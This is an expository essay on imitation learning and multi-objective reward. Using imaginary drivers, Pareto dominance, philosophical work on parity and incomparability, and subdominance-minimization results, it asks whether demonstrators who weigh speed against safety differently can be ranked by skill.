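# Whether demonstrators who trade off competing criteria differently can be ranked by skill

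## Demonstrators, rewards and competing criteria

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of a person or another program, called the demonstrator, performing it. For example, someone steers a robot arm by remote control to move a can from one bin to another two hundred times, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a controller that does the job alone. The approach dates back to ALVINN, a self-driving system from the late 1980s that turned camera images directly into steering commands. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), lists robotics, driving, video games, medical treatment and text generation among the uses of imitation learning.

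Large collections of recordings usually come from more than one person, and some contributors are better at the task than others. Engineers therefore have a reason to identify the good ones and copy them. That plan assumes that "good" has a settled meaning, which is much less clear when one driver is fast and another is careful.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Researchers describe a task as a series of states (in driving, where the car is, how fast it is moving and what is around it) and actions (brake, steer left). A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each possible action. A driver's habits amount to a policy, even if the driver couldn't write them down.

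Behavioural cloning, the simplest method of imitation, uses recorded pairs of state and action to train a policy to predict what the demonstrator would do in a given state. Small errors can carry the machine into states that no demonstrator visited, where it has no examples to copy. In states that demonstrators did visit, it reproduces their habits, including bad ones, because nothing in the procedure separates good actions from bad.

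That separation requires a reward, a function that scores behaviour with a single number. (With the sign reversed it becomes a cost.) The rewards collected over a whole run add up to the return. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since chance plays a part in any run, the quantity worth comparing is the expected return of a policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

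Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. If the reward is known, a machine can use reinforcement learning to search by trial and error for the policy with the highest $J$. Imitation is attractive when nobody has written the reward down, which is usually the case for goals like "drive well".

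Inverse reinforcement learning uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast asking how an expert solves a task, as in cloning, with asking why the expert acts that way. A machine can use the inferred reward to work out what to do on a road that no recording covers, and it may even do better than its demonstrator. The method dates from 2000, and some later work has dealt with its ambiguity, since the same behaviour can fit more than one reward.

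### What skill ordinarily means

The practical case for sorting demonstrators is strong. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people operate simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each supplied fifty demonstrations per task. On a task that involved picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod, a policy cloned from the experienced pair succeeded in 58.7% of trials, and one cloned from the inexperienced pair in 22.0%. A policy cloned from both pairs succeeded in 46.7%, less than the experienced pair's policy, even though it had twice as much data.

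This does not hold for every learner. A network with a memory of recent observations, trained by the same team, scored 73.3% with the pooled data and 66.0% with the experienced pair's data alone, so poor demonstrators can evidently be useful. But the same network scored only 39.3% with the inexperienced pair's data alone, so it still mattered a good deal who had supplied the recordings.

A more recent result comes from a setting closer to everyday use. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. They ranked each participant's recordings by the smoothness of the arm's motion, discarded the worst 40% and trained on the remainder. Mean success rose from 15% to 38%. All five robots improved, although with twenty trials per robot two of the gains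 amount to a single extra success. (The ranking here was of recordings within one person's set, rather than of people.)

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses chess to explain why estimating demonstrators' skill could help. Suppose a machine learns from a large archive of games in which some players are grandmasters and others novices. Standard methods treat all the players alike and absorb the novices' weaknesses. An algorithm that estimates each player's skill from the games could give the grandmasters more weight. The same problem arises when language models are fine-tuned on answers from human annotators whose reliability varies. *REALM* (2026) addresses this case and relies on knowing which annotator gave which answer.

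In chess, both players want to win, and the stronger player is the one who wins more. Similarly, this literature treats one demonstrator as more skilled than another if its policy has the higher expected return under a single reward that all demonstrators are supposed to be pursuing. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) define the optimal policy as the one that maximises expected cumulative reward, and they remark that most imitation algorithms assume every demonstration comes from it. They drop that assumption and let demonstrators differ in how often their behaviour matches the optimum, but they still assume that the optimum is the same for everybody.

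Ranking is straightforward when there is only one reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that expected return then puts all policies in a complete order, so any two either tie or one scores higher. Mandlekar and colleagues used such a reward, which registered only whether the robot had completed the task. It is hard to object to that reward when the task is placing a nut on a rod.

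### Several criteria at once

Many tasks involve competing criteria. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who must store water for the irrigation season and also keep the lake from flooding its shores, though storing more water raises the risk of a flood. A doctor wants an effective treatment with few side effects. A traveller choosing between car and subway may find the car faster and more comfortable, but also more expensive and less reliable.

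Each of these aspects is a criterion, a measurable part of performance where everyone agrees on which direction is better. The farmers and the people on the shore all prefer less flooding and more irrigation water, but they can disagree about the trade-off, that is, how much irrigation water is worth giving up for a given reduction in flood risk.

The reward becomes a list of $k$ numbers, one per criterion, and so does the expected return: $\mathbf{J}(\pi)=(J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi))$. Criteria on which less is better, such as travel time, enter with a minus sign. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the ordering of policies, which is complete with a single reward number, is then only partial. If one policy is ahead on the first criterion and behind on the second, the two lists alone do not determine which policy is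 preferable.

Some comparisons remain easy. A policy Pareto-dominates another (the term honours the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the notation that Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, and most others use, with $\succ_P$ for "dominates":

$$\pi \succ_P \pi' \iff \big(\forall i:\ J_i(\pi)\ge J_i(\pi')\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\exists j:\ J_j(\pi)>J_j(\pi')\big)$$

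Three imaginary drivers take the same route. Ana needs 20 minutes and has 4 near-misses per 100 trips, Ben needs 26 minutes and has 1, and Carl needs 27 minutes and has 5. Ana and Ben both dominate Carl because each is faster and safer than he is. Neither Ana nor Ben dominates the other, since Ana is faster but Ben is safer.

The Pareto front consists of the attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies that could be carried out, then

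$$PF=\{\,\mathbf{J}(\pi):\ \pi\in\Pi,\ \text{and no } \pi'\in\Pi \text{ satisfies } \pi'\succ_P\pi\,\}$$

Some writers use the name for the policies rather than their results, but the difference matters little. From a point on the front, the only way to gain on one criterion is to lose on another. Whether a point is on the front depends on all attainable results, including those from driving that nobody has recorded. Neither Ana nor Ben is dominated by anyone in their group of three, but this does not guarantee that either is on the front, because a fourth driver might manage 19 minutes with no near-misses.

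To restore a complete order, somebody has to supply a rule that turns the list into one number. Roijers and colleagues call this rule a scalarization function. The simplest is a weighted sum, $w_1J_1+\dots+w_kJ_k$, whose weights express the trade-off. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the best-known statement of the view that such a number is always available. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't remove the separate criteria and implies only that someone could convert them into one. The conversion needs weights, and people may be unable to state theirs, particularly when the decision is made by a committee whose members have different preferences.

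How much of this applies to demonstrators depends on why they differ, and recent papers describe similar data in two ways. Pan and colleagues use recordings of electric-car drivers as an example of people whose skill varies widely. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, also use driving, but their two drivers are both experts, one of whom puts speed first and the other safety. They hold that real datasets typically come from operators who each have their own, often unstated, priorities. If drivers differ in skill, a learner should find the better ones and copy them, but if they differ in priorities, it is not obvious that any of them are better.

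### Two parents and a robot

The second description has a precursor in a four-page paper, *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009). In its example, a married couple want a robot to drive their children to school, and both offer to teach it. One drives very aggressively and the other too passively. Both prefer fewer crashes and shorter rides, but they weigh these criteria differently. Da Silva writes that "no individual driving profile can be singled out a priori as better".

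The assumption about preferences is deliberately weak. Demonstrators must agree on the order of outcomes within each criterion, which da Silva calls comonotonicity, but they may disagree about any combination of criteria. The robot has no information about how either parent weighs crashes against minutes. Da Silva rejects letting one parent do all the teaching as unfair, since there is in principle no ranking of the humans by quality, and wants the robot to keep some of each parent's style.

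This argument combines two reasons. The first is that the parents value the outcomes differently. The second is that each style suits some situations better. Bolder driving saves a lot of time and adds hardly any risk on some stretches of road, while caution is better on others. The second reason would hold even if the parents agreed about values. It also suggests that a robot that was bold and cautious in the right places could beat both parents on both criteria, in which case neither parent is on the Pareto front.

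The proposed remedy has two stages and extends an earlier procedure in which a single human criticised a robot that was learning to intercept a ball. In the first stage, each parent demonstrates the drive several times, and the robot stores pairs of what it perceived and what the parent did. Because the combined data mixes two styles, a robot that used it directly might switch between them at random. In the second stage, the robot performs simulated drives and the parents criticise them. Each stored pair has a confidence value. Praise raises the confidence of the pairs used in that drive and blame lowers it, in proportion to the critic's reputation.

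Parents have reputations because they might otherwise praise whatever resembles their own driving. They all start with the same reputation. After a critique, the robot drives again and compares the new crash count and duration with the old. The critic's reputation rises by a fixed step if the new drive is Pareto-better and falls by the same step if it is Pareto-worse. If one criterion improves and the other deteriorates, the reputation stays the same. A parent who keeps defending an ineffective style should lose influence over time.

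This is a neat way to judge critics without knowing what they value, but it doesn't settle the cases where the parents disagree. A critique that saves four minutes but causes an extra crash earns neither credit nor blame. The robot must still act in such cases, and its choice will depend on the confidence values, which reflect who praised what and how much reputation they had. The mechanism therefore produces a trade-off between speed and safety that neither parent chose.

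Rare events are also a problem, because the comparison uses the crashes in particular drives, and most drives have none. A critique that makes the robot faster and somewhat more dangerous will usually be followed by a shorter ride with no crashes, which counts as a Pareto improvement. Comparing averages over many simulated drives would help.

da Silva tested none of this. The paper is a model without experiments, and it offers no proof that the reputation rule makes honest criticism the best strategy, only the stated belief that it is enough to induce cooperation. Experiments, and even a way to measure the quality of a solution, were left for later.

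The problem it posed does not depend on the remedy. Can demonstrators who trade off competing criteria differently be ranked by skill before anyone has decided how to weigh those criteria against each other? If not, which comparisons between them still hold, and what can a machine still learn from the demonstrators?

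## The argument that skill has no ranking without a trade-off

Da Silva thought that nobody could call either parent the better driver in advance. The argument for this has four premises.

1. To rank people by skill is to rank them by how well they do by some measure.
2. The task has several criteria.
3. Each of the two people is better than the other on one criterion.
4. Nothing in their behaviour or in the task fixes the exchange rate between the criteria.

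If all four are true, anyone who ranks the two people has assumed an exchange rate between the criteria. The best objections come largely from philosophers, who were writing about careers, composers and cricket pitches rather than people who teach robots. These objections are easier to judge with some figures.

### Four drivers and a price

Ana, Ben and Carl, the imaginary drivers from before, now go by the names Fast, Cautious and Clumsy, and a fourth driver called Middling joins them. All four drive the same route, and their figures are long-run averages. An assessor who wants a single number can convert near-misses into minutes:

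$$\text{cost}=t+p\,n$$

Here $t$ is minutes per trip, $n$ is near-misses per 100 trips, and $p$ is the weight given to near-misses, which is the number of extra minutes per trip the assessor would accept to avoid one near-miss per 100 trips. A weight of 2 means accepting 200 extra minutes over 100 trips to avoid one near-miss. Lower scores are better.

| Driver | Minutes per trip | Near-misses per 100 trips | Cost at price 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 6 |
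|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 44 |
| Cautious | 26 | 1 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 32 |
| Middling | 25 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 43 |
| Clumsy | 27 | 5 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 42 | 57 |

Fast and Cautious tie when $20+4p=26+p$, which gives $p=2$. Fast is better when $p$ is lower than this, and Cautious is better when it is higher. Two assessors who watch the same drives and agree on every figure can therefore rank the pair in opposite orders if one would spend up to 150 minutes to avoid a near-miss and the other up to 250.

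Clumsy ranks last for every $p \ge 0$, because his cost exceeds Fast's by $7+p$, Cautious's by $1+4p$ and Middling's by $2+2p$. A negative $p$ would mean counting a near-miss as a good thing.

Middling beats Cautious only at prices below 0.5 and Fast only at prices above 5, so no price puts her first. Yet none of the other three dominates her, since she is quicker than Cautious and safer than Fast. A rota in which Fast and Cautious drive alternate trips does dominate her, because it averages 23 minutes and 2.5 near-misses, which is better than Middling on both criteria. The rota's cost is always halfway between Fast's and Cautious's, so at any price at least one of them costs no more than the rota, which costs less than Middling. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues rely on the general fact that the average results policies can attain form a convex set, which means that any point on a straight line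 between two attainable results is also attainable.

The argument so far assumes that the criteria are combined as a weighted sum. Suppose a delivery firm instead accepts any driver who averages at most 25 minutes and at most 3 near-misses. Of the four drivers, only Middling passes. Fast has one near-miss too many, Cautious is a minute too slow, and Clumsy exceeds both limits. The rota would also pass if the firm looks only at averages. No constant exchange rate between minutes and near-misses reproduces this rule, because an extra minute matters only if it takes a driver over the limit. The conclusion should therefore be that a ranking requires some rule for combining the criteria, though not necessarily a constant exchange rate.

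### Better at what?

People often compare drivers without measuring anything. When a passenger says that Fast is the better driver, everyone seems to understand. This appears to count against the idea that ranking by skill means ranking by some measure.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that every comparison of value has the form "X is better than Y with respect to V", where V is what she calls the covering consideration. The claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete without a V, because it might concern creativity, chess or spelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* lists several other writers who hold that a comparison makes no sense unless it specifies the respect in which things are being compared.

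For Chang, a covering consideration can be just a list of everything relevant, such as salary, interest and free time for a career. "Skill at driving" could likewise be a label for travel time and near-misses taken together. Such a V is enough to support some verdicts, such as that Clumsy is the worst of the four, but it doesn't determine how to combine the items on the list.

Chang's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incommensurable values describes a piano competition judge who fails to keep to V, which in this case is musical talent. The judge must choose between Anastice and Beatrice, and defends giving Anastice the prize by citing her delightful phrasing. Phrasing contributes to talent, but the defence fails if Beatrice is more talented overall. Chang notes that people who can't settle a comparison often switch to an easier one, such as novelty or pleasing the sponsor. An engineer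 who ranks drivers by speed because speed is easy to record makes the same kind of switch.

Peter Geach reached a similar view through grammar in *Good and Evil* (1956). Someone who can see only that a distant object is red can learn that it is a red car from a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes who sees that it is a car. Nobody can establish that something is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car, because "good" doesn't describe a thing apart from the noun it goes with. Something good of one kind need not be good of another, just as a big flea is not a big animal. By the same logic, a good getaway driver need not be a good school-bus driver, and Fast and Cautious might each be the better candidate for one of those jobs.

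A more serious worry is that "measure" suggests a number, which comparison often doesn't need. Chang's *Introduction* distinguishes two ideas that are often confused. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both, and incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them. Things can be ranked without a common unit, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Likewise, the passenger can prefer Fast without ever having thought of a price.

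This is right, but it does little damage. To place Fast above Cautious overall is to judge that six minutes a trip matter more than three near-misses per 100 trips. If the passenger weighs the two at a constant rate, that rate is below 2, whether or not the passenger could state it. The ranking commits her to one side of the line and not to an exact figure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the engineering counterpart: a different performance metric typically creates a different ranking of policies. (Skill can also mean ability, what drivers could do if asked, and averages like these do not measure it.)

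### Several criteria, and a lead on each

The argument fails for chess at its second premise, because only winning counts. Driving has many criteria, and Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passenger comfort, as well as the effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other motorists and the climate.

Even if all of these criteria matter only for the sake of a single thing, such as human welfare, an assessor still has to decide how to trade them off. Knox and colleagues propose a reward for driving in units of money, but this requires putting one sum on a near-miss and another on a minute of delay, and the ratio of the two sums is the exchange rate. Amounts of a single value may also be hard to compare. Chang recalls John Stuart Mill's point that pleasure varies in quality as well as quantity. It may be hard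 to say whether the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun is greater than the sharp pleasure of good news, though both are pleasure.

It can be hard to establish from recordings that each driver leads on one criterion, because near-misses are rare. Suppose two equally careful drivers make 100 trips each and have five near-misses between them. Chance alone would produce a split of four to one or more uneven in three cases out of eight. The example avoids this problem by stipulating long-run averages, but the rates in real recordings may not match those averages, so some pairs of demonstrators who seem to trade speed against safety may differ only in speed.

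Even with perfect data, two people who each do better on one criterion can still be easy to rank. Chang gives the example of commuting, where the train is relaxing because the traveller needn't worry about traffic, and driving is relaxing because the car is reliable. If the tracks are rickety and the trains hopelessly late, the train is still clearly less relaxing overall. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the starker example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where nobody would hesitate even though neither option dominates the other.

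There are drivers like this too. A hypothetical driver, Reckless, takes 25 minutes and has 60 near-misses per 100 trips. She is a minute quicker than Cautious, so Cautious doesn't dominate her. Their ranking reverses at a rate of 1/59, about one second per trip. Only an assessor who would refuse even two extra minutes on the road to avoid a near-miss could rank Reckless higher, and such a person should not be assessing drivers. With Fast and Cautious, however, sensible people could choose rates on either side of 2. The argument therefore rests mainly on the fourth premise, that nothing fixes the rate.

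### What might fix the exchange rate

Drivers presumably drive as they do for a reason, so their behaviour is evidence of the rate at which they trade one criterion for another. Suppose each driver could have driven in any of the four ways and chose the one they judged best. Then Fast's trade-off rate is at most 2 and Cautious's is at least 2. This is information about what each driver wants, but each is the better driver by their own rate, and the recordings don't establish whose rate should be used to compare them.

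The inference is also imprecise, since any price from 0 to 2 would have led to Fast's choice. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), which tried to infer simulated people's preferences and skill together, suggests that this ambiguity is worse for inexpert people, whose actions are partly random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the usual assumption of one shared reward as a natural extension of learning from a single expert. That assumption supplies a common price, but it isn't evidence that the drivers have one.

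Perhaps the task itself determines how the criteria should be traded off. This objection can be built from Geach's essay. He insists that "good" describes things, and that once the noun is settled, the standard no longer depends on anyone's tastes. A person who understood cricket but didn't care about it could still explain what makes a good wicket for batting. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for can't say what a good one is like, but only because he doesn't fully know what "hygrometer" means. Geach compares "good" to "the square of": no single multiplier turns every number into its square, yet each number has exactly one square. On this view, a person who understands what drivers are for should be able to say whether Fast or Cautious is the better driver.

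A hygrometer is for measuring humidity, and there is little else to judge it on. The purpose of driving is to get people somewhere quickly and unhurt. From that purpose we can tell which direction is better on each criterion, and we can rule out the exchange rate between time and near-misses at which Reckless would win. It is much harder to see how we could tell from it whether avoiding a near-miss is worth 150 minutes or 250. Geach concedes that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man", and he thinks "event" is too empty a word to carry any standard of goodness. Nouns evidently differ in how fully they determine such a standard. "Ambulance driver" determines it more fully than "driver" does, because it implies something about how much delay matters.

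More facts about the results wouldn't necessarily settle a ranking. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel before surgeons offer it to a patient. Sharing organs over longer distances evens out access between regions but adds transport time and risk to the organ. The team simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US data and recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance for each. They could then discard the dominated policies. They left the choice among the rest to the policy community, because further simulation would not have determined how many deaths a given gain in equality is worth.

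Law, custom and instructions are better candidates, since they come from people with the standing to set the trade-off or at least limit it. Law sometimes does this without any weighing. If Fast can manage 20 minutes only by breaking the speed limit, she may be disqualified as a model however much saving a minute matters. An instruction such as "safety first" gives safety more weight than any trade-off in the table and ranks the four Cautious, Middling, Fast, Clumsy. Chang reports James Griffin's view that legal or moral consensus can extend the standards people use to choose between options that were previously morally incomparable. Custom can do this too, but only locally, so Fast could be the better driver in one city and Cautious in another. Knox and colleagues observe that values, preferences and driving culture may differ substantially between regions, and that the ideal might therefore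 be to design many reward functions.

These sources rarely produce an exact weight for near-misses against driving time, but a range is often enough. Each pair of drivers has at most one weight at which their order reverses, so any range that excludes that weight settles their order. The order reverses at 2 for Fast and Cautious, 5 for Fast and Middling, and 0.5 for Cautious and Middling. If a dispatcher decides that avoiding a near-miss is worth between five and twelve hours of driving, which is a weight between 3 and 7.2, Cautious is first, Clumsy is last, and only the order of Fast and Middling is open. Lowering the upper limit to eight hours, a weight of 4.8, completes the ranking. A range of 1 to 3 puts both Fast and Cautious above Middling but doesn't settle which of those two is better. Narrowing it to 1.9 to 2.1 still wouldn't separate them, but their weighted totals would differ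 by at most 0.3 minutes a trip, so it would hardly matter which of them the machine copied.

The fourth premise is therefore false in some workplaces and true in others. Where a rule or an instruction limits how much of one criterion can be traded for another, calling the resulting ranking arbitrary would be unfair. But no one could work out that ranking from the driving alone, and a learning algorithm that receives only recordings doesn't have the dispatcher's range of acceptable trade-offs.

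One could also hold that a correct exchange rate between the criteria exists and we just don't know it. Wang says that only a minority of philosophers who work on such choices hold this view, and that most think some of these choices would be hard even with complete knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to ranking demonstrators, because an engineer who doesn't know the correct rate has to assume one.

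### Unranked does not mean equally skilled

If neither driver is better, it doesn't follow that they are equally skilled. Chang's *Hard Choices* explains why, using a test that traces back in part to work by Leonard Savage in 1954 and Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A+ is a slightly improved A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. So if A+ isn't better than B, A and B were not equal. In Chang's example, a diner finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier, and still finds neither tastier after whipped cream improves the pie.

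If Fast finds a quicker way through one junction, her figures become 19 minutes and 4 near-misses, and she dominates her former self. She still doesn't dominate Cautious, who has three fewer near-misses, so dominance gives no reason to think that the old Fast and Cautious were equals. Judging them equal also requires a trade-off between time and near-misses. If each near-miss counts as 2 minutes, the original pair tie at 28 minutes, and the improved Fast wins with 27.

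Dominance makes the test easy to pass, however, since it also fails to rank Cautious above Reckless. A fairer version ranks one driver above another if she is better at every sensible trade-off rate. If sensible rates run from 1 to 3, the improvement moves the rate at which Fast and Cautious tie from 2 to about 2.33. That is still inside the range, so the improved Fast still does not rank above Cautious. The improvement has to be small for this to work. If Fast cut her time to 16 minutes, the tie would move to about 3.33, and she would be the better driver throughout the range.

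Chang considers the objection that people can't be sure that "neither is better", because comparisons between very different things are easy to get wrong. For matters of taste, she answers that the taster has authority over what tastes better to her. Nobody has that authority over who drives better. Her other example is closer to ranking drivers. An appointments committee reads everything that two philosophers have written, consults widely, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee can have positive evidence for this conclusion and isn't just admitting ignorance. That seems plausible if the members share an idea of talent, but less so if they each weigh the criteria differently.

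If neither Fast nor Cautious is better and they are not equal, they would usually be called incomparable. Chang proposes a fourth relation of value besides better, worse and equal, which is being on a par. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes things on a par as different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

Chang's argument starts with Talentlessi, an invented sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative. She then imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it incredible that any one of these steps could make a comparable pair incomparable. If none does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

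Whether this works for drivers depends on how one compares them. Cautious dominates Clumsy, and she still would if his trips were shortened to 26 minutes, with 5 near-misses. At 25.9 minutes she would no longer dominate him, so a six-second difference would leave no verdict on which of them is better. Chang allows for this by restricting her principle to cases where people can balance one respect against another. She says that under a bare rule of dominance, the pairs (10, 9) and (9, 10) are simply incomparable. By her account, then, Fast and Cautious are incomparable if dominance is the only basis for comparison. They can be on a par only if an assessor can weigh minutes against near-misses, at least roughly.

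The proposal is contested. *Parity and Comparability* objects to the step-by-step part of the argument and to the principle behind it. "Skilled driver" may instead be vague, so that every trade-off rate between 1 and 3 is a permissible way of making it precise. Chang has granted that the small-improvement test alone is consistent with vagueness, but she resists inferring incomparability from several permissible rankings. The ranking of Fast and a near-twin with 20.2 minutes and 3.9 near-misses also reverses at a rate of 2, and it would be odd to say that two such similar drivers can't be compared.

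Under all of these views, neither Fast nor Cautious is the better driver until someone has decided how to trade off the criteria. The views differ on how an engineer who has room for only one of the two drivers may choose. Chang holds that if options are incomparable, or if how they compare is indeterminate, nothing in their relation rules out tossing a coin, but if they are on a par, a coin toss is never a proper way to choose. An algorithm that only checks for dominance can't distinguish these cases. As Wang points out, it keeps both options whether they are equally good, they can't be ranked, or anyone would prefer one of them.

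## Comparisons that hold under every trade-off

Clumsy came last at every price in the table of four drivers because each of the other three dominates him. Dominance has the same effect with any number of criteria. Write $f_k(x)$ for the cost of behaviour $x$ on criterion $k$, and suppose that $x$ costs no more than $y$ on any criterion. Then, for any weights $w_k\ge 0$,

$$w_k f_k(x)\le w_k f_k(y)\quad\text{for every } k,$$

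$$\text{and therefore}\quad \sum_k w_k f_k(x)\le \sum_k w_k f_k(y).$$

The upper line multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number, and the lower line adds the results. Conversely, if $y$ is better than $x$ on even one criterion, an assessor who puts all the weight on that criterion will prefer $y$. Dominance therefore captures exactly the comparisons that hold under every set of non-negative weights.

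The comparison also holds under many rules that aren't weighted sums. A delivery firm that sets limits on average time and near-misses would never accept a driver while rejecting one who dominates him. The same is true of any rule applied to the averages, as long as doing worse on a criterion never helps. The comparison can fail under rules that apply to single trips. For example, a firm that fines drivers for each trip over half an hour might prefer a driver who is slightly slower on average but more consistent.

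Dominance is transitive, and nothing dominates itself. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which uses dominance to choose among language models, uses these two properties to prove that every finite group has at least one undominated member. Otherwise, each member would be dominated by another, and following that chain would eventually lead back to an earlier member, which by transitivity would dominate itself. The proof requires exact dominance because "too close to call" isn't transitive. A may be within measurement error of B, and B of C, even when A and C clearly differ.

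Dominance gives only a partial order. Of the six pairs among the four drivers, it ranks only the three that include Clumsy. Extra criteria usually reduce the share of pairs it can rank. If criteria were statistically independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen drivers dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two criteria, 1 in 16 with five, and 1 in 512 with ten. Dominance is usually more common than this because real criteria are often correlated. For example, an inattentive driver may well be both slow and dangerous. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with language models that people compare in blind votes. It excludes a model only if another scores strictly higher on each of code, mathematics and instruction-following, and three models remain.

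### Outperforming demonstrators without ranking them

A machine that beats a demonstrator on every criterion has done better by the demonstrator's own standards, however they weigh the criteria. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) built an imitation method on this fact in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*. Their method aims to beat each demonstration individually on every criterion. Many earlier methods try to match or beat the demonstrators' average, which every bad demonstration makes worse.

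Their guarantee extends the two-line proof above by letting each demonstration $i$ have its own weights, $w^{(i)}$. If the imitator dominates demonstration $i$, its cost under $w^{(i)}$ is no higher than the demonstration's, whatever the weights behind the other demonstrations. The learner doesn't need to estimate any of the weights or assume that they are the same for everybody, but it does need the criteria and which direction is better on each.

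They call behaviour $\xi$ "$\gamma$-superhuman" if it does at least as well on every criterion as a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ drawn at random from the population, with probability at least $\gamma$:

$$P\big(f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \text{for every } k\big)\ \ge\ \gamma$$

An imaginary imitator that averages 22 minutes and 2 near-misses dominates Middling (25 and 3) and Clumsy, so it is 50% superhuman among the four drivers. It doesn't dominate Fast, who is quicker, or Cautious, who has only 1 near-miss. This percentage is hard to optimise directly, because a small change in behaviour either has no effect on it or makes it jump. Ziebart and colleagues replace it with a measure of how far the imitator is from dominating a demonstration, which they call subdominance. For criterion $k$ it is

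$$\text{subdom}_k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\Big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+\beta_k\Big]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope $\alpha_k$ sets how heavily a shortfall on criterion $k$ counts. The margin $\beta_k$ requires the imitator to win by some distance, so that it has a better chance of also beating people whose recordings it never saw. The total is either the sum over the criteria or the largest single term.

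With slopes of 1 and no margin, the imitator's subdominance is 2 against Fast, because the imitator takes two minutes longer, and 1 against Cautious, because it has one more near-miss. Its subdominance is 0 against Middling and Clumsy. Having two fewer near-misses than Fast doesn't lower the imitator's subdominance, because the formula counts any lead as zero.

The imitator falls short of Fast on one criterion but can still be better overall. Its cost at price $p$ is $22+2p$, which is lower than Fast's when the price is above 1 and lower than Cautious's when it is below 4. An assessor who thinks the right price is from 1 to 3 therefore has no reason to choose any of the four drivers over the imitator, and doesn't need to decide between Fast and Cautious first.

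Training proceeds in rounds. The algorithm starts with some cost weights and computes the best behaviour under them. It then looks for demonstrations that this behaviour fails to beat by the margin, adjusts the slopes, and raises the weights on the criteria where the behaviour falls short. Demonstrations that the behaviour already beats by the margin on every criterion have no influence, so the worst ones drop out without anyone labelling them as bad. If 70 of 100 demonstrations have no influence on the final result, the behaviour should dominate at least 70% of new demonstrations on average, provided that they come from the same population.

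Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people, who each moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. The targets had a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels and were at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The team trained on 200 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. The six criteria were squared position, speed and acceleration, summed over the movement, both along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

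The behaviour learned by the new method dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations, compared with 50% for the best behaviour under the weights found by an older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The older method looks for one set of weights that makes the demonstrations as a whole probable, assuming that behaviour is exponentially less likely the worse it scores under those weights. Discarding the slowest training demonstrations raised the older method's result to 72% at most. It made the new method slightly worse because it removed demonstrations that resembled those in the test set, and the older method was ahead after the team had discarded about 70% of the training data. When the team also discarded the slowest demonstrations from the test set, the new method led at every level.

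These are good results for a task in which people differ mainly in how precisely they move. Most of the recordings evidently fell some way short of what was attainable, since one behaviour could beat them on six criteria at once. The experiment provides much less evidence about people who are all close to the Pareto front but trade off the criteria differently.

### When no policy beats everyone

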